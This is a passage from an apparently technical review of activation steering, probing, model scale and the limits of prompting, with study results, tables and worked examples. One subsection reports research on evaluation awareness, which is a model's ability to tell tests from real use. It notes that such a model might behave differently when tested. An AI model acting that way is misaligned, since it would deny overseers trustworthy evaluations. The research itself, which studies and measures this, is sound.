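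Bodin and colleagues also tested an approach for people who don't have the training data. They used membership inference, which estimates from a model's outputs whether it trained on a given text, to pick the 128 most likely training examples from each group. On Tülu, this beat random selection by 0.009 to 0.014, though the uncertainty interval for the largest gain just included zero. On Llama, every method did worse than random selection, by 0.058 to 0.454. In the worst case, the chosen examples scored 0.489, while the examples that looked least like training data scored 0.915. Selecting examples this way is therefore risky when the pool may not contain the real training data, which is the situation the approach was meant for.

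The experiment covers only refusal, which models represent well. Most scores were already close to 1, so better data could have raised them only slightly. Nobody has repeated the test on a concept that models represent weakly.

### Why a stronger push eventually does harm

Raising the steering strength α increases the probability of words related to the concept only up to a point. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved this in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* for a simplified model in which the output layer reads the steered activation directly. Each word's score then changes in proportion to α, but at its own rate.

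Suppose that a model is about to write "the" with a probability of 90 per cent, "please" with 9 per cent and "kindly" with 1 per cent. A politeness vector at α = 1 adds 2 to the score of "please", 3 to that of "kindly" and nothing to that of "the". Softmax turns the new scores into these probabilities:

| α | "the" | "please" | "kindly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
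| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 6% | 94% |

At strength α = 2, the model is very polite and still varies its words. At α = 5, it writes "kindly" almost regardless of whether the word fits. "Please" is just as polite, but its probability rises and then falls as α increases, because another word's probability grows faster. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that nearly every word's probability rises and falls this way, and that words belonging to the concept peak at a higher α than other words do. So at some range of strengths, the concept is prominent and the model still uses a varied vocabulary. The peak depends on the preceding text, so no single α is best for every prompt.

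The proof assumes that each concept is a separate set of words and that the model has learned its training data perfectly, neither of which is true of real models. But the predicted patterns also appeared in tests on 11 language models, from a small GPT to recent ones.

Another problem is that each layer between the intervention and the output normalises its input, which keeps the activation's direction but removes most of the information about its length. If the steering vector v is perpendicular to the activation h, a push as long as h turns the activation by 45 degrees, and one three times as long turns it by 72 degrees. With a strong enough push, later layers receive almost the same input whatever the user wrote, because the steering vector mostly determines its direction.

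This fits what Bas and Novak saw when they raised the steering coefficient from 1 to 20. The judged strength of the trait peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, because the trait is hard to recognise in incoherent text. Coherence and relevance to the question fell from the start and approached zero. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting habits, benefited from stronger steering. Averaged over all trials, relevance was 44.0 out of 100 with steering and about 80 with prompting, though the steering average may include coefficients that nobody would use in practice.

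The number of tokens steered also matters. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), an experiment on reducing toxicity in Gemma 2-2B, reports that repetition and perplexity (a measure of how unlikely a text is) rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. Steering fewer tokens did less damage, but each usually needed a stronger push to get the same effect.

Some ways of pushing harder do more damage than others. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) compared difference-of-means steering with a method that makes the model attend more to an instruction in its prompt. Fluency dropped sharply as the steering vector got stronger, but only gradually as attention to the instruction increased. Boosting attention works with activations the model computes from text, so it probably keeps the model closer to states in which the later layers work normally.

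### What strength costs

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how far a model can be steered without losing more than a set amount of ability. The study tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering worked best, then looked for the strongest effect in each direction that kept losses on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. A setting counted as a success only if it worked again on new questions, both for the behaviour and for the three tests.

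| Permitted loss | Settings with any steering, out of 56 | Behaviour changed again | Abilities held up again | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 |

With a 1-point limit, the behaviour nearly always changed as intended, but the abilities usually failed the second test. Some of those failures probably occurred because the test was too small. Raj required the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval to stay within the limit. If steering changed 5 per cent of 1,500 answers, with as many corrected as spoiled, the true loss would be zero but the interval would still reach about −1.1 points. Raj acknowledges this problem. The more informative results for 3 and 5 points suggest that modest steering usually causes an acceptably small loss of ability. On average, steering raised the probability of the desired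 answer by only about 12 percentage points.

The limit protected only the abilities Raj had included in it. At the settings chosen for a 3-point loss, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, and perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6 per cent. The mathematics test had just 64 questions, so the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 settings. Stronger pushes generally raised perplexity more, with a rank correlation of 0.82 when Raj measured each push relative to the typical length of the activations.

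Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off with a broader set of 11 measures, covering language quality, general abilities, safety and bias. For most methods with an adjustable strength, side effects grew as the concept became more prominent. No form of activation steering expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompting baseline without doing more damage. Very weak steering sometimes improved other abilities, but these gains disappeared or turned into losses when the researchers reversed the vector. That suggests the vectors carried something besides the intended concept, and a larger α would amplify that too.

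In Raj's free-text tests, steering worked in both directions for sycophancy but not for hallucination, although the examples and strength seemed adequate for both. Each vector came from 900 examples, and the strengths had passed the 3-point limit. On a scale from 0 to 4, steering against sycophancy lowered its judged score from 2.29 to 1.35, and steering towards it raised the score to 2.77. Steering in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08. The same hallucination vectors had mostly worked as intended on a two-choice test of truthfulness. In free text, pushing either way may have made the models less accurate, so a rise in hallucination after a positive push would not by itself show that the vector controls it.

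## Are concepts easier to separate and steer in larger models?

When more examples and stronger steering both fail, someone who can't retrain a model may still be able to switch to a larger one. The larger model might separate the concept more cleanly in its activations, change its behaviour more under steering, or represent concepts that the smaller model lacks. One of these can happen without the others, for the same reasons that probe and steering results can differ within a single model. There is fairly strong evidence that larger models separate concepts better, but nobody has yet shown that size reliably makes steering easier or harder.

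### Truth in three Llama models

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) made an early comparison of LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used simple statements whose truth or falsehood the models had very likely learned, such as statements about which of two numbers is larger. In the 7B model, representations of the number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false comparisons separated, but the direction that pointed towards truth for "larger than" pointed towards falsehood for "smaller than". In the 70B model, one direction pointed towards truth for both. Probes trained on one topic also transferred better to other topics in the two larger models.

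Such a probe might detect only whether a text is likely. As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that was neither true nor false and ended in a likely or an unlikely word. On some datasets, these probes did worse than chance at detecting truth. This makes sense for negated statements, since the most likely word after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false.

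They also tried to make the 13B and 70B models treat false statements as true, and the reverse. They scaled each push to the gap between average true and false statements in that model, as measured by the probe. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled the altered statements as confidently as real ones. These are averages over the four sets of true and false statements used to find the direction:

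| How the direction was found | Change attempted | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | False to true | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Difference of means | True to false | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression | False to true | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Logistic regression | True to false | 0.28 | 0.99 |

Steering with logistic regression seems to work about three times as well in the larger model as in the smaller one, but the gain is small with difference of means. The apparent effect of size therefore depends heavily on the method, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

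### How probe error falls with size

The best evidence on separability comes from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, in which Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 base models (models without chat training) from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The six tasks included judging truth, spotting harmful requests and recognising sycophancy. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a probe's error is 1 minus its AUROC.

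With a million labelled examples, the error on truth fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. A power law fits the seven sizes well:

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of N multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86, so the formula gives an error of 0.098 at 7 billion parameters and 0.084 at 14 billion. In the other families, a doubling reduced the error by 7 per cent (Ministral-3) to 24 per cent (Qwen3.5). The error fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and family.

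Probes also needed fewer labels on larger models. To get halfway from chance-level error to its lowest error, a probe needed about 8,200 labels on the 0.5B model and 240 on the 72B model. The decline was uneven, since a probe needed about 2,100 labels on the 7B model but just under 1,000 on the 3B model. Still, using a larger model can make up for some missing examples when the aim is to read a concept.

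A classifier that only looks at which words occur can do well on many publicly available safety datasets. To rule out such shortcuts, Wu and Wei built pairs of texts that differ only in the part that decides the label, such as whether a named person served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps. They also kept each kind of fact entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data.

The lower probe error in larger models probably isn't due to the probe's extra capacity, even though their longer activation vectors give it more weights to fit. Wu and Wei did not run control tasks like those of Hewitt and Liang to check this, but adding a hidden layer to the probe hardly changed its accuracy. They also probed OLMo-3 7B at several points in its training, and the error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the finished model, although the vectors stayed the same length. OLMo-3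 32B still had an error of 0.177 after 15,000 steps, higher than the finished 7B model's, so a larger model early in training can separate a concept less well than a smaller, fully trained one.

Some of the improvement probably comes from knowing more facts rather than representing truth more cleanly. A model that never learned where someone served can't tell whether a statement about it is true, however well it represents truth in general. Marks and Tegmark largely avoided this problem by using statements the models were likely to know.

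### Can larger models tell that they are being tested?

Concepts are not always easier to separate in larger models. Researchers disagree about how size affects evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use, which matters because a model that notices a test might behave differently during it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) examined 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that the signal for evaluation awareness grows with size as a power law. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models, with more sizes in some families, and found no power law.

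Both studies built a difference-of-means direction at each layer from about 200 examples and tested it on a separate set of 400 prompts. Manek's AUROC scores at the best layer were:

| Family | Score at each size |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B: 0.71, 1.5B: 0.79, 3B: 0.79, 7B: 0.69, 14B: 0.75, 32B: 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 0.76, 9B: 0.66, 27B: 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B: 0.87, 3B: 0.69 |

With 200 test prompts of each kind, the standard error of a score is about 0.025, so the decline in Gemma is unlikely to be due to chance.

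Chaudhary and colleagues had left Qwen out of their main analysis because they suspected that it had seen benchmark data in training. Manek checked this by giving the models the first 60 per cent of each test question to complete, and by comparing the questions' predictability with that of similar questions. Neither check suggested that the models had memorised the test questions. The original power law also has weaknesses. It is based on how far the AUROC lies from 0.5, so a probe that ranks the prompts backwards counts as a success. Apart from Qwen, only Gemma 3 was tested at more than two sizes, and its largest model was an outlier.

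Manek's scores could fall even if larger models separate tests from real use just as well as smaller ones. Wu and Wei trained on up to a million labels and tested on text built in the same way, while Manek took a direction from 203 pairs and tested it on a different dataset. Manek also took the direction from answer tokens but scored prompts by averaging over all their tokens. A larger model might represent the distinction clearly along some other direction. But when Manek asked the models which prompts were tests, Gemma's accuracy also fell, from 77 per cent at 2B to 51 per cent at 27B, where guessing would get 50.

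The best layer also shifted with model size, from near the end of the network in the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models to the very beginning in the 14B and 32B models. The best layer in a small model may therefore be a poor guide to the best layer in a large one. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models represent the distinction more abstractly. The 14B result doesn't support that well, because its best score came from layer 1, where Manek recorded activations before attention had added any context, so the score can depend only on which words a prompt contains.

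### Two steering results that disagree

Billa tested five models from the Pythia series on 23 of the controlled two-answer concepts, such as Europe or Asia, and reported that the number of steerable concepts rises from 5 to 9. That number doesn't come from steering. Billa counts a concept as steerable if its logit-lens accuracy exceeds 10 per cent at any layer, and reports the measured effect of steering separately:

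| Pythia model | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts above the lens threshold, out of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average rise in the target answer's probability (percentage points) | 1.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Rank correlation between lens accuracy and steering | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The lens count rises steadily up to 2.8 billion parameters and then stops rising. The measured effect of steering more than triples between the smallest and largest models, but it is already as large in the 410M model as in the 6.9B one. Apart from the smallest model, there is no sign that steering gets stronger with size. The lens predicts steering better in the larger models, perhaps because more of their concepts score above zero on both measures.

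Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering gets weaker. They used multiple-choice questions about refusing harmful requests and steered Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, trying every layer. They summarised the largest effect in each model, y, with a curve:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

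where x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, so nearly all of the decline happens between the two smaller models. It also has three adjustable numbers and only three models to fit, so a good fit says little about whether steering really declines exponentially.

Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models do more computation after the vector is injected, which weakens its effect. They also found that steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at every size, possibly because safety training had already made the models refuse almost as much as they could. If that is right, how much steering can change a model depends partly on how often it refuses to begin with, which may also differ between sizes. They studied only one behaviour and did not scale the steering vectors to the size of each model's activations.

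### Why the same coefficient gives unequal pushes

Suppose a small model has activations of length 20 and a politeness vector of length 4, while a large model has activations of length 100 and a vector of length 10. Suppose also that both respond in the same way to a push of the same relative size: for every 10 per cent of the activation's length, the share of polite answers goes up by 5 points. Steering both with α = 1 gives:

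| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation length | 20 | 100 |
| Vector length | 4 | 10 |
| Push as a share of the activation | 20% | 10% |
| Gain in polite answers | 10 points | 5 points |

The large model looks half as steerable as the small one, although we built the two to be equally steerable. If the large model's vector had length 30 instead, the push would be 30 per cent of the activation, the gain would be 15 points, and the large model would look more steerable than the small one. Giving the vectors equal lengths doesn't solve the problem either, because a push of length 5 would be 25 per cent of the small model's activation and 5 per cent of the large one's.

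One solution is to set the push as a fixed share, c, of the activation's length:

h' = h + c‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

With c = 0.1, the push has length 2 in the small model and 10 in the large one, and both gain 5 points.

The length of steering vectors varies between models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) measured it as a share of the activation's length in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The share ranged from 0.12 to 0.27, with no clear relation to model size. Differences between model families can be far greater. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a length of about 1,150 for the Chinese vector in a Qwen-3 model and about 24 in a Llama-3.2 model, although the two models' activations contain similar numbers of values.

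### A steering trend under stricter controls

Wu and colleagues audited 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They computed each steering direction as the difference between a model's mean activations on sentences about a concept, such as Paris, and on neutral sentences. They first steered the Qwen3 models at a fixed layer with a raw coefficient, and measured the probability of the target's first token. The effect rose steadily from the 0.6B model to the 14B model, which looks like a capability that emerges with size.

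They then made the test stricter. They scaled each push to the activation's length and measured how much steering raised the log-probability of words for the target (Paris, France, Eiffel) relative to words for a control concept (Tokyo). A concept passed only if its own direction raised this difference, the control's direction lowered it, and random directions had no such effect.

They also stopped choosing the layer and strength by hand. They divided 24 concepts into four groups, found the combination that worked best on three of the groups, and scored it on the fourth, repeating this until every group had served as the test. Choosing settings on the same concepts used for scoring would have made every model look better, possibly by different amounts. The results for Qwen3 were:

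| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, layer and strength fixed by hand | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Pass rate, chosen on other concepts | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Average effect, chosen on other concepts | 9.4 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

With settings chosen on other concepts, steering worked at every model size, and the average effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of size (95 per cent confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73). The hand-picked settings, by contrast, could have suggested that steering collapses in larger models.

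The interval includes zero, so these data neither establish nor rule out a trend. Going from 0.6B to 14B takes about 4.5 doublings, so the top of the interval would mean a total gain of about 3.3 on an average effect of 12, and the bottom would mean a loss of about 0.5. Steerability could therefore be flat, or it could improve enough to matter when choosing a model. Wu and colleagues estimate that excluding a rise of 0.3 per doubling would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

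The effect of size is probably much less certain than this interval suggests. The interval comes from resampling the concepts, which treats the five models as fixed. But the models differ a lot for reasons that seem unrelated to size, as the drop from 17.2 at 1.7B to 6.9 at 4B shows. If we fit a line to the five averages and treat the models as the sample, the interval runs from about −3.7 to +4.3 per doubling in size. Wu and colleagues also warn that the Qwen3 models come from separate training runs and may differ in more than size.

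The audit is also less clear about what caused the original rise. A follow-up analysis used the stricter outcome measure but returned to a raw coefficient and a fixed layer. The slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62, so correcting the push and the layer had not made the slope smaller. Changing the outcome measure seems to have been enough to remove the clear trend. The comparison can't show how much raw units contributed to the original rise, because every version used the new measure.

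Every model did best at the deepest layer searched, 80 per cent of the way through, so the best layer may be even later. Vectors that line up with the output tend to work better at late layers, as in Billa's experiments, and many of the example sentences named the concept. Some of the effect may therefore come from making particular words more likely, which is a fairly shallow form of control.

Scaling the push by activation length is also only a partial fix. If 90 per cent of an activation's length came from a component shared by every text, a push of 10 per cent of the length would be large compared with the differences between texts, which later layers use. In a model without that shared component, the same push would be small compared with those differences. Wu and colleagues accept that pushes that are the same share of activation length may not have equal effects.

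### Which earlier claims hold up

Differences in steering strength can't explain the improvement that Wu and Wei found, because they didn't steer the models. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the examples, so it wouldn't change if all of a model's activations were ten times as long. The same is true of Billa's lens counts.

The claims about steering are less well supported. Ali and colleagues may have steered the 13B model relatively less strongly than the 7B model, but their paper doesn't give enough information to check. Refusal steering weakened across the three Llama 2 models under one steering setup, which doesn't yet establish a general effect of model size. Billa's measured effects have the same problem because the vectors were not rescaled. Marks and Tegmark's comparison is more reliable here because they scaled the steering strength to each model. Their difference-of-means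 results agree reasonably well with the corrected audit that steering works at both sizes and improves at most modestly in the larger model.

Steering had a clear effect in all five of the audit's largest models (24 to 72 billion parameters), ranging from 4.5 in Llama-3.1-70B to 22.9 in Gemma-2-27B. Llama's effect fell from 11.0 at 8B to 4.5 at 70B, and Qwen3's fell from 13.1 at 14B to 4.9 at 32B. These drops may reflect model size, but Wu and colleagues also searched fewer layers and strengths in the large models, which could have lowered the scores. They stored the large models' weights at lower precision to save memory, though this made little difference in Qwen3-32B.

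### Do more concepts become usable?

A gradual improvement can look like a sudden one if we only count the concepts that pass a threshold. Wu and Wei recorded the smallest Qwen2.5 model in which a probe could reach a given error:

| Task | Error of 0.15 | Error of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.5B | 0.5B |
| Sycophancy | 0.5B | 1.5B |
| Harmful instructions hidden in data | 0.5B | 1.5B |
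| Content that breaks a given policy | 1.5B | 3B |
| Truth | 1.5B | 14B |
| Harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak | 3B | 14B |

All six tasks meet the looser standard by 3B, so larger models can't raise the count. At the stricter standard, the count rises from four at 7B to six at 14B, although the underlying error falls smoothly. The plateau in Billa's Pythia series may also be an effect of the cutoff. Average lens accuracy still rose slightly after 2.8B, from 11.1 to 11.8 per cent, but no further concept crossed the 10 per cent line.

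So more concepts meet a fixed standard for reading them in larger models, at least in this family. Frequency may be part of the reason, since Merullo and colleagues found that relations became linear after fewer mentions in OLMo-7B than in OLMo-1B. None of the size comparisons cited here removed a concept from the training text, so they don't test whether size can make up for missing data. No comparable table exists for steering. The closest evidence is the audit's pass rates, which don't rise between 1.7B and 14B.

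### The distance from frontier models

The closest test of whether steering changes with model size only covers models up to 14 billion parameters and uses 24 concepts. Most of these are cities, people, objects and animals, which are easier to steer than abstract concepts. In Qwen3-8B, the average steering effect was 20.4 for objects and 7.5 for abstract concepts such as freedom. The concepts that people most want to control in the largest models, such as honesty, are closer to the abstract kind.

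Developers of frontier models also rarely publish parameter counts, and a single count can be misleading. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Wu and Wei tested a mixture-of-experts Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. Its error on truth was 0.044, between the 0.089 and 0.028 predicted by the trend for ordinary Qwen3.5 models at 3 billion and 35 billion parameters. Probe error also depends on chat training, which lowered it at every size of Qwen2.5, to between 60 and 87 per cent of the base model's.

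Some evidence suggests that steering still works in much more capable models. Billa cites a 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that found directions for 171 emotion concepts and used them to change the model's behaviour. Because the study covered only one model, it can't show whether such directions work better or worse than in a smaller one.

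## Can a prompt supply a concept that training did not?

Someone who can't retrain a model or switch to a better one can still explain the missing concept in the prompt. One sentence is probably enough to explain "bluebird", the invented name for a delayed shipment, because the concept combines others that the model already represents. It is less clear what a prompt can do if the concept isn't a combination of familiar parts, or if the user can show examples but can't put the concept into words.

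Some researchers have proved that a transformer can carry out any computation if it gets the right prompt, while others have proved that no prompt can teach a transformer certain very simple tasks. These results are compatible because the proofs rest on different assumptions about the model, the prompt and the task.

### A prompt as evidence about the task

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) treat a prompt as evidence. They assume that each training text comes from one of many tasks, where a task is whatever determines which words are likely to come next, such as writing a business email in French. A model that predicts these texts as well as possible must behave as if it were working out which task it faces:

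P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(next word | text so far, task) × P(task | text so far)

The sum runs over all the training tasks. The probability of each task starts at its share of the training texts. Bayes' rule then raises it if the text so far is more likely under that task than under the others.

Suppose 90 per cent of the emails in the training data were English and 10 per cent French, and that "Bonjour" opens 20 per cent of the French ones and 0.1 per cent of the English ones. After reading "Bonjour", the model should raise the probability of a French email from 10 per cent to

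(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 96 per cent.

An email's opening line can make a language more probable without changing the network's weights. But if the training data contained no Finnish emails, the probability of Finnish starts at zero. Bayes' rule multiplies this starting probability by the strength of the evidence, so no opening line can raise it.

Genewein and colleagues derive a condition under which prompting an ideal predictor works. If the user wants a single task, and that task made up a non-zero share of the training data, a long enough sequence of ordinary tokens will push the predictor's probability for that task close to 1. The predictor will then predict almost as well as possible.

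Genewein and colleagues also identify two situations in which prompting may fail. The first is when the user wants a mixture of tasks, which can be a problem even if each task occurred in training. The second is when the task is substantially new, meaning that it requires behaviour unlike that of any training task. A coin whose exact bias never came up in training doesn't count as substantially new if the model has seen many similar coins. They concede that it is hard to say what counts for a frontier model, because nobody knows exactly which tasks its training data contain. "Bluebird" probably wouldn't, since the model has practised using newly defined words.

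### Why a prompt can't combine two familiar coins

A prompt can fail on a mixture even when the model has already learned each part. Genewein and colleagues demonstrate this with coin flips, where the best possible forecast is easy to calculate.

Suppose a model was trained on tosses of many coins, whose chances of heads were spread evenly between 0 and 1. After h heads in n tosses of a coin, its best estimate of the chance that the next toss is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Now we want it to predict a different game, in which someone secretly picks one of two coins, with equal probability, and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 20 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent.

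Before the first toss, the right forecast is 0.5. After one head, the 80 per cent coin is four times as likely as the other, so the right forecast is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After ten heads in a row, the coin is almost certainly the 80 per cent one, so the forecast should be 0.80, and further heads shouldn't raise it.

A prompt here is a series of tosses placed before the real ones. It has to contain as many heads as tails, because otherwise the first forecast would not be 0.5. The formula gives these forecasts:

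| Prompt | After one head | After ten heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| One head, one tail | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Two heads, two tails | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Three heads, three tails | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Right forecast for the two-coin game | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Without a prompt, the model's forecast is almost right after one head but far too confident after ten. A prompt of two heads and two tails nearly corrects the forecast after ten heads but worsens the one after a single head. Longer prompts make the model slower to react to new tosses, but the game requires it to react quickly at first and then stop. Prompting fails here because, after any series of tosses, the model gives the most weight to a single bias and less to biases further from it, while the two-coin game requires all the weight to be on 0.2 and 0.8.

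The unprompted model plays the game reasonably well overall. In a more typical run of 50 tosses with 40 heads, its forecast would be 41/52, or 0.79. It makes most of its mistakes early, when there have been too few tosses to tell which coin is in use.

Prompting works much better for a single coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time. After a prompt of 20 heads and 80 tails, the model's forecast for heads is 0.21, and one more head hardly changes it.

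### Which methods worked on the coins

Genewein and colleagues tested this on two small networks: a one-layer transformer and an LSTM (an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time). They trained both on sequences of 100 tosses of random coins, then tried to adapt them to the single 20 per cent coin and the two-coin game, using four kinds of prompt and several ways of changing the weights.

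On the single coin, a soft prompt of six trained vectors made both networks predict as well as the exact solution. Two kinds of trained vector with tighter restrictions did not, and neither did the best sequence of six actual tosses, which the researchers found by trying them all. Six tosses contain too little evidence, because an ideal predictor would give heads a probability of 0.25 after one head and five tails, and 0.125 after six tails. The soft prompt could do better because its vectors put the network into internal states that no six tosses produce. Most of the methods that changed weights also did very well.

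On the two-coin game, no prompt reached the best possible performance. The soft prompt improved the predictions, but even a longer one of 25 vectors didn't close the gap. Full fine-tuning succeeded in both networks, and LoRA succeeded in the transformer, the only network where the researchers could use it. In the LSTM, two methods that changed only the weights at the network's input or output also worked.

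The Bayesian argument strictly covers only prompts made of real tosses, so the failure of soft prompts on the two-coin game is an experimental finding, not a theorem. Soft prompts also needed a lot of data in this experiment, where the researchers trained each one on 256,000 sequences. They are therefore a poor substitute for an explanation when a user has only a few examples, although trained vectors can serve as new words for a frozen model.

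A soft prompt made a transformer with random, untrained weights nearly optimal on the two-coin game, which doesn't fit neatly with the idea that a prompt only selects among training tasks. But the transformer's predictions got worse quickly after 50 tosses, the length of the sequences used to tune the prompt, so the prompt hadn't produced a method that works for sequences of any length. Soft prompts barely affected an untrained LSTM, so what they can do depends on the network's design as well as its training.

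The limit on mixtures also depends on the training data. If training had included only coins with a chance of heads below one third or above two thirds, a balanced prompt would leave the model with two separate ranges of plausible biases. If the training sequences had begun with a short program that specified the mixture to follow, the user could write the program for the two-coin game. Genewein and colleagues call such constructions artificial and unrelated to how developers train frontier models. But textbook problems that describe two coins before listing the tosses somewhat resemble sequences that begin with a program, so a description in words might work for a language model where example tosses don't.

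### What attention lets a prompt change

The coin argument concerns what an ideal predictor would learn from a prompt. A different limit comes from how attention works in a transformer. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) studied prefix-tuning in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* This method places trained vectors at the first positions of every layer, not just in the input. Prefix-tuning can do anything that a soft prompt or a prompt in ordinary words can do, so its limits apply to both.

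Each token divides its attention among the tokens available to it, and the shares add up to 100 per cent. Suppose that in "The keys to the cabinet", the last token gives 60 per cent of its attention to "keys", 20 per cent to itself and 20 per cent to the other words. If a prefix takes half of the attention, the shares fall to 30, 10 and 10 per cent. "Keys" still gets three times as much as "cabinet", and no prefix can change that ratio within the layer. If t is what attention produced before and a is the share that the prefix takes, the new result is

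t' = (1 − a)t + ap,

where p is the prefix's own contribution. With a single prefix vector, p is the same for every text, and only a varies. This fits the earlier picture of a prompt as steering of varying strength, except that the prefix also shrinks the original result. With several prefix vectors, p can vary as well, because different tokens can attend to different parts of the prefix. In the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, however, this attention hardly varied with the input.

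Fine-tuning can change the ratios directly because it changes the matrices that compute them. To see whether this matters, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of digits and then tried to teach them new tasks with a prefix:

| Original training | Task for the prefix | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort in ascending order | Sort in descending order | 0% | 0% |
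| Sort up, sort down, add 1 or add 2, with no sign of which | Do a specified one of the four | 22–25% | 90–98% |
| The same four tasks | Sort up, then add 1 to each number | 0% | 93% |
| The same four tasks | Replace each number with how often it occurs | 0% | 1% |

In the first experiment, the model had learned to attend to the smallest remaining number, but sorting in descending order requires attending to the largest. Full fine-tuning reached 85 per cent on this task. Counting is easy enough for a two-layer transformer to do perfectly, but none of the four original tasks had taught the model to find matching numbers and count them.

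The third experiment is the most relevant to a concept like "bluebird". The model had never sorted a list and added one to each element in a single task, yet a prefix could combine the two skills. So a prompt can produce a new behaviour if the model already has the parts. A language model has far more parts to combine than a toy model trained on four tasks, so it is much harder to predict which concepts a prompt can't supply.

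Petrov and colleagues originally wrote that prompting and prefix-tuning "cannot" learn tasks that need new attention patterns, but softened this to "may not be able to" in a 2024 version, which Genewein and colleagues quote. The softer wording is more accurate because the ratio argument is exact only where the tokens' activations are the same with and without the prefix, as in the first layer. The prefix changes the activations that later layers receive, so their attention can change too, though Petrov and colleagues show that fine-tuning can change it in more ways.

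### Two examples that no prompt can fit

The same formula explains Wang and colleagues' impossibility result. Their simplest dataset has two examples, each two tokens long, with the same last token.

A simplified version shows the problem. Suppose attention at the last token produces (1, 0) in the first example and (0, 1) in the second, and the task is to swap them. Because the last token is identical in both examples, it divides its attention among the prompt's vectors in the same proportions, so p is also identical. To turn (1, 0) into (0, 1) with a prompt that takes a share a of the attention, we need

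(1 − a)(1, 0) + ap = (0, 1),

which means that the first number in p must be −(1 − a)/a. That is negative, or zero if the prompt takes all the attention. Turning (0, 1) into (1, 0) requires the first number in p to be positive. No p can be both, and a longer prompt doesn't help because all its vectors still add up to a single p.

Wang and colleagues confirmed this on three datasets with a one-layer transformer that represents each token with ten numbers. Beyond a certain prompt length, adding vectors no longer reduced the error. Fine-tuning the layer's feedforward network brought the error almost to zero, and so did a rank-2 LoRA update. The feedforward network receives different activations for the two examples, so changing its weights can send them to different outputs.

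The theorem shows that a prompt can fail for reasons other than being too short or badly written. But it is about one layer, and Wang and colleagues need further conditions to prove a limit for deeper networks. It doesn't identify a concept that a language model with dozens of layers can't learn from a prompt.

### How other proofs reach the opposite conclusion

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that a single transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The prompt spells out a program as a list of simple instructions, such as "write a 1", "move left" or "jump to another instruction if this symbol is 0". The transformer carries them out one at a time and records each step in its output, so it can look back at what it has done. Without these written steps, transformers of this kind can't even tell whether a string contains an odd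 or even number of 1s.

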